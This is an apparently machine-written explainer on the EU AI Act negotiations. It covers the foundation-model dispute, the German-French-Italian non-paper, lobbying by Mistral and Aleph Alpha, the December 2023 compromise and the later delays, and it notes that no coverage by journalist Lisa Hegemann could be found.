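# Lisa Hegemann's Zeit Online coverage of the EU AI Act negotiations

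## What was being negotiated, and what did Lisa Hegemann publish about it?

Lisa Hegemann is a journalist who writes in German for Zeit Online, the news site of the weekly newspaper *Die Zeit*. Between 2021 and 2024 the European Union negotiated and passed the AI Act (in German, KI-Verordnung), its general law on artificial intelligence, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on others. After a long dispute, the negotiators also added rules for the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

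What Hegemann wrote about those negotiations remains unknown. Searches for the name together with "AI Act", "künstliche Intelligenz" (artificial intelligence) and the December 2023 deal, and for Zeit Online's digital podcast, found no article, commentary, interview or episode under Hegemann's byline, and no dated page on Hegemann's post, beat or earlier work. Hegemann may well have written about the negotiations, because the searches had large gaps. Zeit Online's author page would not open, and the results included no zeit.de page from 2021 to 2024. The searches also left out terms a German reporter would probably have used, such as "KI-Verordnung", "KI-Regulierung" and "Basismodelle" (foundation models), and the names of the European model developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral. A parliamentary paper cites a January 2023 zeit.de article on the digital minister, Volker Wissing, but gives only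 a web address and no author, so the article cannot be attributed to Hegemann.

### The proposal of 2021

Hogan Lovells' *The AI Act is coming* dates the start of the legislative process to 21 April 2021, when the European Commission, the EU's executive, published its proposal. The Commission chose a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. National parliaments do not have to ratify it or turn it into national law, as the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas explains in *EU-Gesetz zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The decisive text for German companies would therefore come from Brussels.

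Caritas pictures the law as a pyramid. In the Commission's version, at the top were practices the EU would ban outright, such as social scoring, in which a public authority rates people by their behaviour. Below them were high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These would stay legal, but their providers would have to manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Providers of a third group would only have to be transparent. A chatbot's provider, for example, would have to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine. Everything else, including spam filters, would face no new duties.

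German summaries sometimes blurred the distinction between the Act's top two risk levels. Science Media Center's *Endspurt beim AI Act*, for instance, describes the plan as banning certain "high-risk applications" entirely. The Act distinguishes banned practices from high-risk systems, and most of the compliance work concerns high-risk systems.

The scope of the high-risk level was disputed. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Europäische KI-Verordnung* (2023), a motion that the conservative opposition tabled in the German parliament on 4 July 2023, objects to several of the European Parliament's additions. The group wanted software for education to count as high-risk only where it decides who gets into a school or university, not where it merely helps people learn. It wanted to remove the targeted placement of job advertisements from the high-risk list. It also opposed treating danger to the environment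 as a ground for classification, alongside danger to health, safety and fundamental rights, because almost any AI application might then count as high-risk.

### Why ChatGPT did not fit

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a journal article on the Act's development, describes the Act as a hybrid, largely a product-safety framework with some elements of fundamental-rights protection. Product-safety law usually starts from a product's intended use, which the maker of hiring software, for example, already knows. So all of these levels depend on what a system is for.

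A large language model has no such use built in. The same model can write a birthday poem or sort job applications, and the company that trained it may never learn how it is used. *Regulierung von Large Language Models in DSA und AIA-E*, a German legal article, found that neither the draft AI Act nor the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, addressed these models directly. Some of their problems arise before anyone picks a use. In tests the article cites, a predecessor of ChatGPT unintentionally disclosed personal data from its training material. A rule that applies only once somebody builds the model into a hiring tool comes too late to prevent such disclosures.

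After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a gap that had mainly concerned specialists became a political problem. The CDU/CSU parliamentary group called the release a turning point and wrote that no digital application had before reached 100 million users within a month. Most media at the time reported an estimate of two months from the bank UBS. The group added that large language models had since featured heavily in public debate and were already changing the plans for regulation.

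The Council and the Parliament also disagreed about who should carry the duties. A firm that buys access to a model and builds a high-risk product on it must document that product, but the model's developer has much of the information it needs. If the law bound only the firm selling the final product, that firm would be responsible for a model it could not inspect, while binding the developer would impose duties on a company that had not chosen the risky use.

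### The opening positions

The Council, where the member states' governments sit, acted first. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes its position under two of its six-month presidencies. Under the French presidency, certain duties were to apply to general-purpose AI if it might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency then proposed that such AI meet all the duties of high-risk systems.

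That sounds stricter than the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's account, according to which the Council agreed in December 2022 to keep generative AI largely out of the Act and to have the Commission carry out an impact assessment and a consultation first. The Council's text of 6 December 2022 fits both descriptions. It extended the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to a high-risk use, but postponed them until the Commission had specified in a separate legal act how they should apply. A provider could also avoid them by ruling out every high-risk use in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Little in the text would therefore have bound a company like OpenAI from the start. The ministers adopted it six days after ChatGPT's release, too early for the chatbot's success to have shaped it.

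Germany supported the Council's position only with a written declaration reserving the right to seek further changes. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion blamed disunity in the governing coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats. The group could cite the government's own answer to a parliamentary question, which showed that the justice and economy ministries formally shared the lead on the AI Act while Wissing's digital ministry was supposed to negotiate in Brussels. The group also said the quarrel had badly weakened Germany's negotiating position, but this is an opposition party's judgement of its rivals. From January 2023 Wissing publicly warned against an AI Act built mainly on bans and said he was concerned about a majority sceptical of AI in the European Parliament.

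The Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release. It added an Article 28b, which, according to Taylor Wessing, brought the term "foundation model" into the legal text for the first time. The term covers a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many different tasks. Developers of such models would have duties whatever the risk category of the eventual use, and could no longer avoid them with a disclaimer in the instructions. They would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, check the suitability of their training data and supply documentation that downstream companies could use. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on.

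In its July motion the CDU/CSU-Fraktion accepted that buyers of a model need enough information to meet their own obligations, but wanted to narrow the article considerably. It wanted the documentation duties to apply only to very large developers, whom the law would list by clear criteria, as in the Digital Services Act. Smaller developers would face only the rules for systems that are not high-risk. The group wanted the copyright duties removed because it thought they belonged in copyright law. It also complained that the Parliament had defined "foundation model" and "general purpose AI system" too similarly. The two terms led to different obligations, so a company unsure which one described its product could not tell which rules applied.

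The group made these demands because it worried about industrial decline and feared that Europe would end up merely buying foundation models from others. It cited a feasibility study by LEAM, a German initiative for building large AI models, according to which about 73 percent of foundation models came from the United States and another 15 percent from China. These figures show how far behind Europe was in 2023, but they don't establish that regulation was the cause, and the AI Act was not yet in force.

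### How the two texts became one

The EU turns such positions into a single law through the trilogue, a series of closed meetings between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Parliament sends the members responsible for the file, who for the AI Act were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release). The country that holds the Council presidency speaks for the governments, and the Commission, which wrote the original proposal, helps broker a deal. The negotiators work through the competing versions article by article and often leave the hardest points for a last long session. The Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the resulting political compromise, so the industry association Bitkom (2023), commenting the morning after the AI Act deal, did not expect the final decision until the following year.

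The procedure lets national governments shape a text even after the Council has adopted its position. The Council's negotiator needs enough of them behind any compromise, so a few large states can hold up a deal. The negotiators aimed to finish by the end of 2023. Visser (2023) reported in *AI Act* that the talks were at a standstill in late November because Germany, France and Italy wanted to exempt foundation models from the Act's strict rules.

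## Why did Germany and France resist binding rules for foundation models, and how did Hegemann cover it?

The German and French governments argued that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. They also feared that binding rules would hurt Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI and Google. No article by Hegemann was available, so the evidence on the dispute comes from the governments' own paper, lobbying documents released under freedom-of-information rules, and other journalists' reports.

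### From tiers to deadlock

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering different duties for different foundation models. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, describes a top tier for "very capable" models. These are models whose abilities exceed the state of the art and may not yet be fully understood. Outside auditors would regularly vet them, and their developers would need a strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a think tank, expected this tier to cover models from about ten companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

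Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, attributes the tiers to the Parliament and Spain, which held the Council presidency. Before releasing a high-impact model, a developer would have to arrange red-teaming, in which testers try to get around the model's safeguards. After release, outside reviewers would check the model and its data for bias and security problems.

Talks on the plan broke down on Friday 10 November, at a technical meeting on foundation models. France and Germany led the resistance and wanted the proposed approach withdrawn, arguing that it would hurt companies such as Mistral, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. Spain no longer had a clear mandate, and the Parliament's representatives left the room together, as Visser reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss,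 said the following Wednesday that the Act's chance of passing had at that moment looked like "maybe 0% or 10%".

A week after the walkout, the German and French industry federations, BDI and MEDEF, wrote to the negotiators to oppose the two-tier rules, Visser reported. That weekend, Reuters and Euractiv obtained a joint paper in which Germany, France and Italy took the same position.

### What the non-paper asked of developers

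Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a non-paper, an informal document stating a negotiating position. The three governments accepted rules for general-purpose AI systems that people can put to specific uses, but not for the underlying models. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for those models and rejected the two-tier approach.

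The mandatory part was the model card, in which a developer would describe how a foundation model works, what it can do and what its limits are. Developers would have to make a card available for each model. The governments took their examples of what a card could cover from industry practice: the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They set no minimum standard beyond "some level of transparency and security".

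An AI governance body could help write guidelines and check how developers applied the cards. Companies could easily report a developer that broke the code, and the body would publish suspected violations. At first nobody would face sanctions. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could set up a system of sanctions. Before doing so, it would wait for an observation period of unstated length to end, analyse the failures and assess the impact of possible remedies.

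The Parliament, by contrast, wanted duties in the law itself, including one to reduce foreseeable risks. Suppose a developer's tests showed that its model rated job applicants with foreign names lower. Under the non-paper, the developer could meet the mandatory element by reporting the result on the model card, while the Parliament's Article 28b would also require it to address the bias.

Press accounts of the paper differed considerably. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, described the commitments as voluntary but binding on AI providers of any size, repeating a contradiction in the governments' own wording. DailyAI, which also relied on Reuters, called the agreement stricter than the proposed AI Act, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's postponement of all sanctions. Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023)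 was closer to the text, reporting codes of conduct without an initial sanction regime. Bareis understated the proposal's strictness by writing that it contained no external check. It did provide for one, although the governments wrote only that the new body "could" check the cards.

Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* called the paper a U-turn, which is only partly fair. The three governments still accepted rules for general-purpose *systems*, as the Council had in December 2022, but rejected the statutory duties for *models* that the Parliament had since added.

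### Uses or models

The governments mainly argued that risk comes from how a model is used. A model that suggests recipes in one product may help screen patients in another, and only the second use calls for strict rules. On this view, regulating the model itself would burden harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. Bitkom backed the non-paper and added that a model's size doesn't determine how risky it is. It also argued that a developer can neither foresee nor fully prevent the effects of applications that others build.

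Bareis replied that the adaptability of foundation models is the reason to regulate them. A security flaw or discriminatory bias in one model can spread to the products built on it, such as cancer detection, teaching software and credit checks. A small company that rents access to the model can filter the output or change supplier, but it can't repair the fault. At best, it would learn from a model card that the fault exists.

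Bareis concluded that the non-paper would move *all* compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to thousands of small firms and public agencies. This is an overstatement, because developers would still have had to produce the cards, and makers of high-risk products would also have had duties under the Parliament's version. But Bitkom's point about unforeseeable uses does not cover faults already in the model, such as leaks of personal data, which the developer can best correct.

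The industrial argument probably mattered more to the ministers. Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications, not the technology, if it wanted to be among the leaders in AI. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, said at a meeting with French and Italian officials and industry representatives that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe.

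Daniel Privitera, who heads the KIRA centre on AI risks, disagreed. He said in an interview with Visser that letting developers in the United States write their own rules would harm Europe, and proposed limiting strict rules to the strongest models. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that opposes monopolies, told Corporate Europe Observatory that Europeans were more likely to build applications on American models than to compete with them. In that case, most European companies would be customers, and lighter duties for developers would mainly help their American suppliers.

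Under a tiered system, the heaviest duties would have fallen mainly on companies much larger than Mistral and Aleph Alpha were in 2023, so concern for the two companies as they then stood doesn't easily explain why the governments opposed tiers. Their opposition makes more sense if they expected the two companies to reach the top tier, or if they rejected any duties on models on principle.

### Would the rules have crippled European developers?

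Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral, wrote that the Act's rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European large language models. He also helped start an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability risks.

The legal scholar Philipp Hacker has cited a much lower estimate, that compliance would cost about 1 percent of what a developer spends on building a model. Mistral raised 105 million euros within four weeks of its founding. Even if it had spent all of that on development, 1 percent would have been roughly 1 million euros, which would hardly have stopped the company.

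The percentage would be higher for cheaper models, though, because some of the work, such as writing documentation or hiring auditors, costs about the same for any model. If compliance cost a fixed 1 million euros, it would take 1 percent of a 100-million-euro budget but 10 percent of a 10-million-euro one. The estimate is therefore good evidence against the claim that the rules would amount to a ban, but weaker evidence that small developers would barely notice them. Tiers would have reduced this problem by reserving the most expensive duties for the most capable models.

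Aleph Alpha's founder, Jonas Andrulis, complained about legal uncertainty in a written statement to the German parliament. The drafts contained many undefined legal terms, which standards bodies and regulators would have to define and which the European Court of Justice might clarify only years later. He said customers were already raising the risk of future violations in contract negotiations, and many companies were holding back on innovation. An estimate of testing and paperwork costs would miss such losses. But the risk he described applied to every AI application, including the uses that the three governments wanted the Act to regulate, so exempting foundation models would not have removed it.

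A Stanford University study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that model developers largely failed to meet the Parliament's proposed requirements. They rarely disclosed enough about their data, computing power or model deployment. So the rules would have changed how developers worked, even if the direct cost was small.

### What the lobbying records show

Aleph Alpha had close contact with the German government. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counts 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including meetings with Chancellor Olaf Scholz, Habeck and Wissing. In August the government also invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg. The company first registered in the Bundestag lobby register (2025) on 17 August 2023, more than two months after the start of the period covered by the count.

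The campaign group LobbyControl obtained Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, in which the company asked lawmakers to regulate only the use of AI models, not the models themselves. The German government took the same position in November. This agreement does not show that the company changed the government's mind. The Commission's 2021 proposal already classified AI by its use, and Wissing had warned against an overly restrictive law in January 2023, months before the recorded meetings.

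The economy ministry (BMWK) also sought contact with companies itself. In an internal memo, its staff proposed a round table with senior managers from ten of Germany's largest listed companies and from start-ups including Aleph Alpha, to learn about the companies' views and plans. In another passage from the ministry's files, which Corporate Europe Observatory dates to April 2023, officials recommended making the ministry "visible" on AI because the subject was getting so much media coverage.

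Mistral's access in Paris and Brussels is striking for a company that had about twenty employees. Its representatives met Roberto Viola, head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after the company was founded. It opened a lobbying office over the summer, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023). President Emmanuel Macron invited Mistral to dinner at the Élysée Palace along with Dust, another French start-up. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, later wrote that he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce a measure based on it the next. This is unusually direct testimony of influence, though it comes from Dust rather than Mistral, and Polu did not identify the AI Act as the subject.

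O had changed position since 2022, when, as a minister, he called for more regulation, even if that meant different rules in Europe and the United States. France's transparency authority later barred him from lobbying former government colleagues. He and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, nevertheless sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Google and Meta.

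American companies lobbied on a much larger scale. Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report counted 97 meetings on AI that year between senior Commission officials and outside parties. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group's later figure for the corporate share in 2023 was 78 percent, down from 86. In the European Parliament, members had reported 277 meetings on AI by 12 October, two-thirds of them with industry. Google, Microsoft and the American Chamber of Commerce had the most. These counts measure access but not what anyone conceded.

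The released documents show what the companies wanted. In March 2023 Microsoft told the Commission to regulate "the risk of the applications and not ... the technology". The three governments used similar wording in November. Microsoft later asked the negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that are not on the market. Meta sent member states a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material.

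The American companies disagreed about the tiers, however. Microsoft argued in a paper dated 13 October that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. A few days later, Google asked the negotiators to reject the top tier. Because Microsoft's paper predates the first public report of the tiered plan, on 17 October, Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the company had inside knowledge.

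The most serious allegation is that Mistral lobbied on behalf of large American companies. In February 2024, Mistral and Microsoft announced a partnership that included a 15-million-euro investment, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the negotiations. According to Bertuzzi, many participants had noticed that the large American companies lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front. No released document shows that it did, and the American companies may have lobbied less because three large governments were already arguing for lighter rules.

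### The last weeks before the deal

On 20 November, the Spanish presidency thanked the three governments and said it would keep working towards an agreement, while the Parliament rejected the proposal in their non-paper. Visser did not expect a qualified majority in the Council for statutory rules. Such a majority needs states with at least 65 percent of the EU's population, and Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half. They needed only one more country to block a text.

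On 27 November DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, and other technology associations criticised the proposed model rules as unclear in scope and definitions. The next day a group of AI experts wrote to the German government that an Act weakened by dropping foundation models would be "a historic failure". Visser reported on 30 November that Germany's data protection authorities also opposed self-regulation.

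The decisive trilogue began on 6 December with the question still open. The negotiators were still meeting the next day, when Science Media Center (2023) briefed journalists with Hacker and the legal scholar Sandra Wachter. Media outlets had reported an agreement on foundation models, but the details were unclear.

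## What did the final compromise contain, and how did Hegemann judge it?

The negotiators reached a political deal on the night of 8 to 9 December 2023, after almost three days of talks that Schwartmann and Köhler's *GPAI-Modelle und das erste KI-Gesetz der Welt* calls a marathon. The deal imposed duties on model developers, which Germany, France and Italy had opposed, and allowed police to use live face recognition in cases where the Parliament had wanted to forbid it. Hegemann's verdict on the deal is unknown, but industry, legal scholars and civil-rights groups clearly recorded theirs.

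### Duties for every model, and more for the largest

The dispute over rules for AI models, which had nearly derailed the law in November, ended quickly. Negotiators apparently settled it in their first session and turned to police powers in the second, according to Henning's article *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* on the digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

The European Parliament announced after the deal that every developer of a general-purpose AI model (the term that replaced "foundation model") must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a detailed summary of the training content. Developers must also inform companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits.

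The summary was less demanding than the word "detailed" suggests. Philipp Hacker explained at a Science Media Center briefing that, under the January 2024 text, a developer with 20 billion pieces of training data would not have to check each one for copyright. It could describe the datasets and add some explanation, following a template from the AI Office, the Commission's new body for supervising models. Hacker thought this was sensible.

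Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate and red-team those models, protect them against cyberattacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the Commission. The December deal also required reports on energy efficiency. By January little else remained of the environmental rules, and Hacker called this a missed opportunity.

The law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold that Kuqi and Mueller (2025) also give in their introduction to the Act for computer scientists. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token, a word or piece of a word, in the training text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens:

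6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 operations

The threshold is about 32 times higher. In December 2023 the Commission believed that only OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini exceeded it, far fewer models than The Future Society had expected in October. Training runs have since grown, and many more models now exceed it. A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Its developer can argue that it doesn't, and the Commission can classify a smaller model as systemic because of its abilities or reach.

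Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters and architecture public don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for downstream companies. They still have to respect copyright and publish the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. Björn Ommer, a computer scientist in Munich who spoke alongside Hacker, said researchers had pressed for the exemption because openness creates transparency, but he saw a conflict over powerful open models that people could use dangerously.

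Two days after the deal, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open model that matched or beat GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks, as Hacker noted in the Verfassungsblog essay *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). Mixtral uses about 13 billion parameters for each token, so by the rule of thumb it would cross the threshold only after training on some 128 trillion tokens, more than 400 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. A model as capable as the one behind the original ChatGPT could therefore fall under the lightest set of duties. Hacker counted the lack of mandatory basic safety standards and the treatment of open-source models among the law's gaps.

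### Who gained what on the models

The Parliament got two tiers of statutory duties, both of which the three governments had rejected in their November non-paper. It also got sanctions, which the non-paper would have postponed. The final Act lets the Commission fine a model developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

In return, the Parliament gave up its demand that *every* developer reduce foreseeable risks. If a model is below the threshold and the Commission has not classified it as systemic, its developer must describe the model's limits but does not have to correct a bias against, say, job applicants with foreign names. The company that sells the finished hiring software must address that bias. For most models, the result is fairly close to the model cards that the three governments wanted, except that the duty is now enforceable.

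The compromise also kept codes of practice but changed their role. Developers of systemic-risk models may use them to show that they comply until European technical standards exist. The codes spell out how to meet a legal duty, whereas the non-paper would have used them to replace one. Table.Media's *Base model regulation in the AI Act* (2023), an opinion piece from the week after the deal, argued that the two tiers helped European start-ups and did not harm companies such as Aleph Alpha. That is plausible for a company below the threshold, though Mistral and Aleph Alpha both hoped to grow.

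### Face recognition and the police

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a database. The Parliament's June 2023 position would have banned all live use of it in public spaces. The governments wanted exceptions for the police and largely got them.

The deal bans live identification by police in publicly accessible spaces except to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a specific and present terrorist threat, or to find someone suspected of a crime on a fixed list. Henning published the list of changes that the Council demanded during the talks, which named 19 kinds of offence. The final Act drops computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods, leaving 16 offences, including murder, rape, armed robbery and environmental crime.

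Police need approval before each use. In urgent cases they may begin without it but must apply within 24 hours, half the time the Council had asked for. The Council's list mentioned approval only by a judicial authority. The final text is weaker because it also accepts approval by an independent administrative authority. Hacker warned that in countries such as Poland and Hungary, formally independent authorities had quickly lost their independence in practice.

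The Parliament did better on software that sorts people by traits such as religion, political opinion or sexual orientation. The Council had wanted to allow this where the trait was directly linked to a specific crime or threat. The deal banned it, although the final wording leaves room for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. The Council prevailed on emotion recognition, which the deal bans only in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

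The rules on searching recorded footage changed more than any other part of the compromise after the December agreement. The Parliament had demanded a court's permission for these searches, while the Council wanted only to classify the search systems as high-risk. The agreement limited the searches to people convicted or suspected of a serious crime. The January draft no longer listed the qualifying offences and required only some connection to a crime, as the magazine of the online retailer Galaxus reported. Hacker found these safeguards much too weak. He feared that police could wait a few days and then search the recordings under the looser rules, even for political purposes.

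The final Act requires approval for such searches no later than 48 hours after they begin, except when police use them to make an initial identification of a possible suspect based on objective facts linked to the offence. This is an important gap, because identifying an unknown person is an obvious reason to run the search.

These exceptions do not themselves give police new powers. As Hacker stressed, a member state must first pass its own law permitting the technology, and it may set stricter limits. The Act sets a minimum level of protection, so what German police may do depends largely on the Bundestag.

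### From the deal to the vote

Germany's consent was uncertain for several weeks. Table.Media's *Political agreement on the AI Act* (2023) reported on 10 December that the deal differed in places from what the German government had wanted and that specialists still had to write much of the detail. In *Europäischer Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz verabschiedet*, a statement from the Social Democrats' parliamentary group, Marvi and Zorn called the agreement a great success and asked for a strong supervisory authority.

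Their coalition partners, the Free Democrats, objected above all to the rules on biometric recognition in public spaces, Visser reported on 12 January 2024, adding that the compromise was at risk. The MEP Svenja Hahn led for the party on the Act. The party, whose digital minister, Wissing, had objected to too much regulation, now also complained that the Act did not protect citizens enough.

A German refusal could still have endangered the text, but the member states approved it unanimously on 2 February, according to a press release from the German justice ministry, which was headed by the Free Democrat Marco Buschmann. ZEVEDI (2024), a German research centre on digitalisation, quotes the release in its podcast. The approaching European elections probably helped. Fortune (2023) had pointed out in December that a delay into the new year could expose the law to the turmoil before the elections,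 and reopening the text in February would have carried the same risk.

The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Gesundheitsindustrie BW, *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2024). The Council formally adopted it in May, and it entered into force on 1 August.

### Too much law or too little

German industry thought the negotiators had gone too far. Bitkom (2023) called the deal a success for show, at the expense of business and society. Its main complaint was still that the Act regulates models and not only their uses. The association liked the codes of practice but said they would cover only a small part of the requirements, while the law rigidly fixed the rest. The South Tyrolean news site stol.it reported a warning from the industry federation BDI that the rules for models would reduce legal certainty because they rested on immature criteria.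 Consumer protection minister Steffi Lemke, a Green politician, saw the same law as protection against the risks of a new technology.

Bitkom was right that the duties attach to the model. Its point about codes now looks weaker, because the Act states developers' duties in broad terms and the code of practice published in July 2025 spells out how to meet them on transparency, copyright and safety. Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the code, while Meta refused. The two signatures are hard to reconcile with Cédric O's warning of an effective ban, though they don't prove that compliance is cheap.

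Aleph Alpha (2023) had "moderately" welcomed the deal on 12 December, before the text was available. The company thought late changes had probably prevented overregulation in some areas. It repeated Andrulis's complaint about undefined legal terms and said rules stricter than those elsewhere would put Europe at a disadvantage.

Hacker judged that Europe was better off with the text than without it. He cited the narrow and fairly proportionate minimum rules for models, the minimum limits on biometric surveillance, and the codes, through which companies could contribute knowledge of their own industries. He also welcomed the probable failure of the three governments' opposition. He criticised costs that the quarrel over Mistral and Aleph Alpha had drawn attention away from. He argued that anyone who can afford to build an advanced foundation model can afford to comply, but that a small company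 making a high-risk product often faces a considerable hurdle. In medicine, banking and insurance, the Act was added to existing law without fitting it properly, so companies would have to do similar work twice.

Ommer was less sure that the Act would help. He had hoped for clear rules but saw many grey areas, which large companies could afford to navigate and small ones might find too risky. The law could then protect large companies from competition, although it was supposed to restrain them.

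Civil-rights groups criticized the exceptions. Daniel Leufer of Access Now told reporters that "huge flaws will remain in this final text", according to NPR (2023). Rights groups also objected to weak protection for people subjected to AI at borders and to developers' option to have their systems exempted from the high-risk category. Angela Müller of AlgorithmWatch told Henning that the compromise contained far more bans than the Commission's original draft, but also many loopholes. The rules on recorded footage were weakened a few weeks later, which supports this criticism.

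### What happened to the timetable

The Act applies in stages. PwC's *Europäisches Parlament verabschiedet Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* says the bans apply six months after entry into force, the model rules after twelve months and the rules for high-risk systems after 36. The 36-month figure is correct only for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Other high-risk systems, such as hiring software, originally had 24 months.

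The rules for AI models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. Since then, developers have had to disclose the sources of their training data and whether they collected web pages automatically, as Junge Welt's *Neue EU-Regeln für KI treten in Kraft* (2025) reported. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Hacker had criticised this advantage for established companies when it appeared in the January draft.

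The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026, moved both deadlines for the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 Act | 2 February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
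| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. This partly supports Aleph Alpha's warning about undefined terms. It is also awkward for the position Germany and France took in 2023, because they had preferred rules for particular uses of AI to rules for models, and the rules for uses were the ones that were delayed.

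The amendment also addressed Hacker's complaint about duplicated work by changing the EU's machinery regulation along with the AI Act. Bitkom (2026) praised the agreement for sparing manufacturers double testing and documentation, but wanted more. Under the amendment, the AI Office takes over central oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to the law firm DORDA.

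Germany missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities because its governing coalition had collapsed in late 2024, as Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act* explains. The cabinet later approved an implementing bill. A paper submitted to the Bundestag in 2026 objects that the bill contains no limits on remote biometric identification, and that an interior ministry draft would give federal authorities wide powers to use it.
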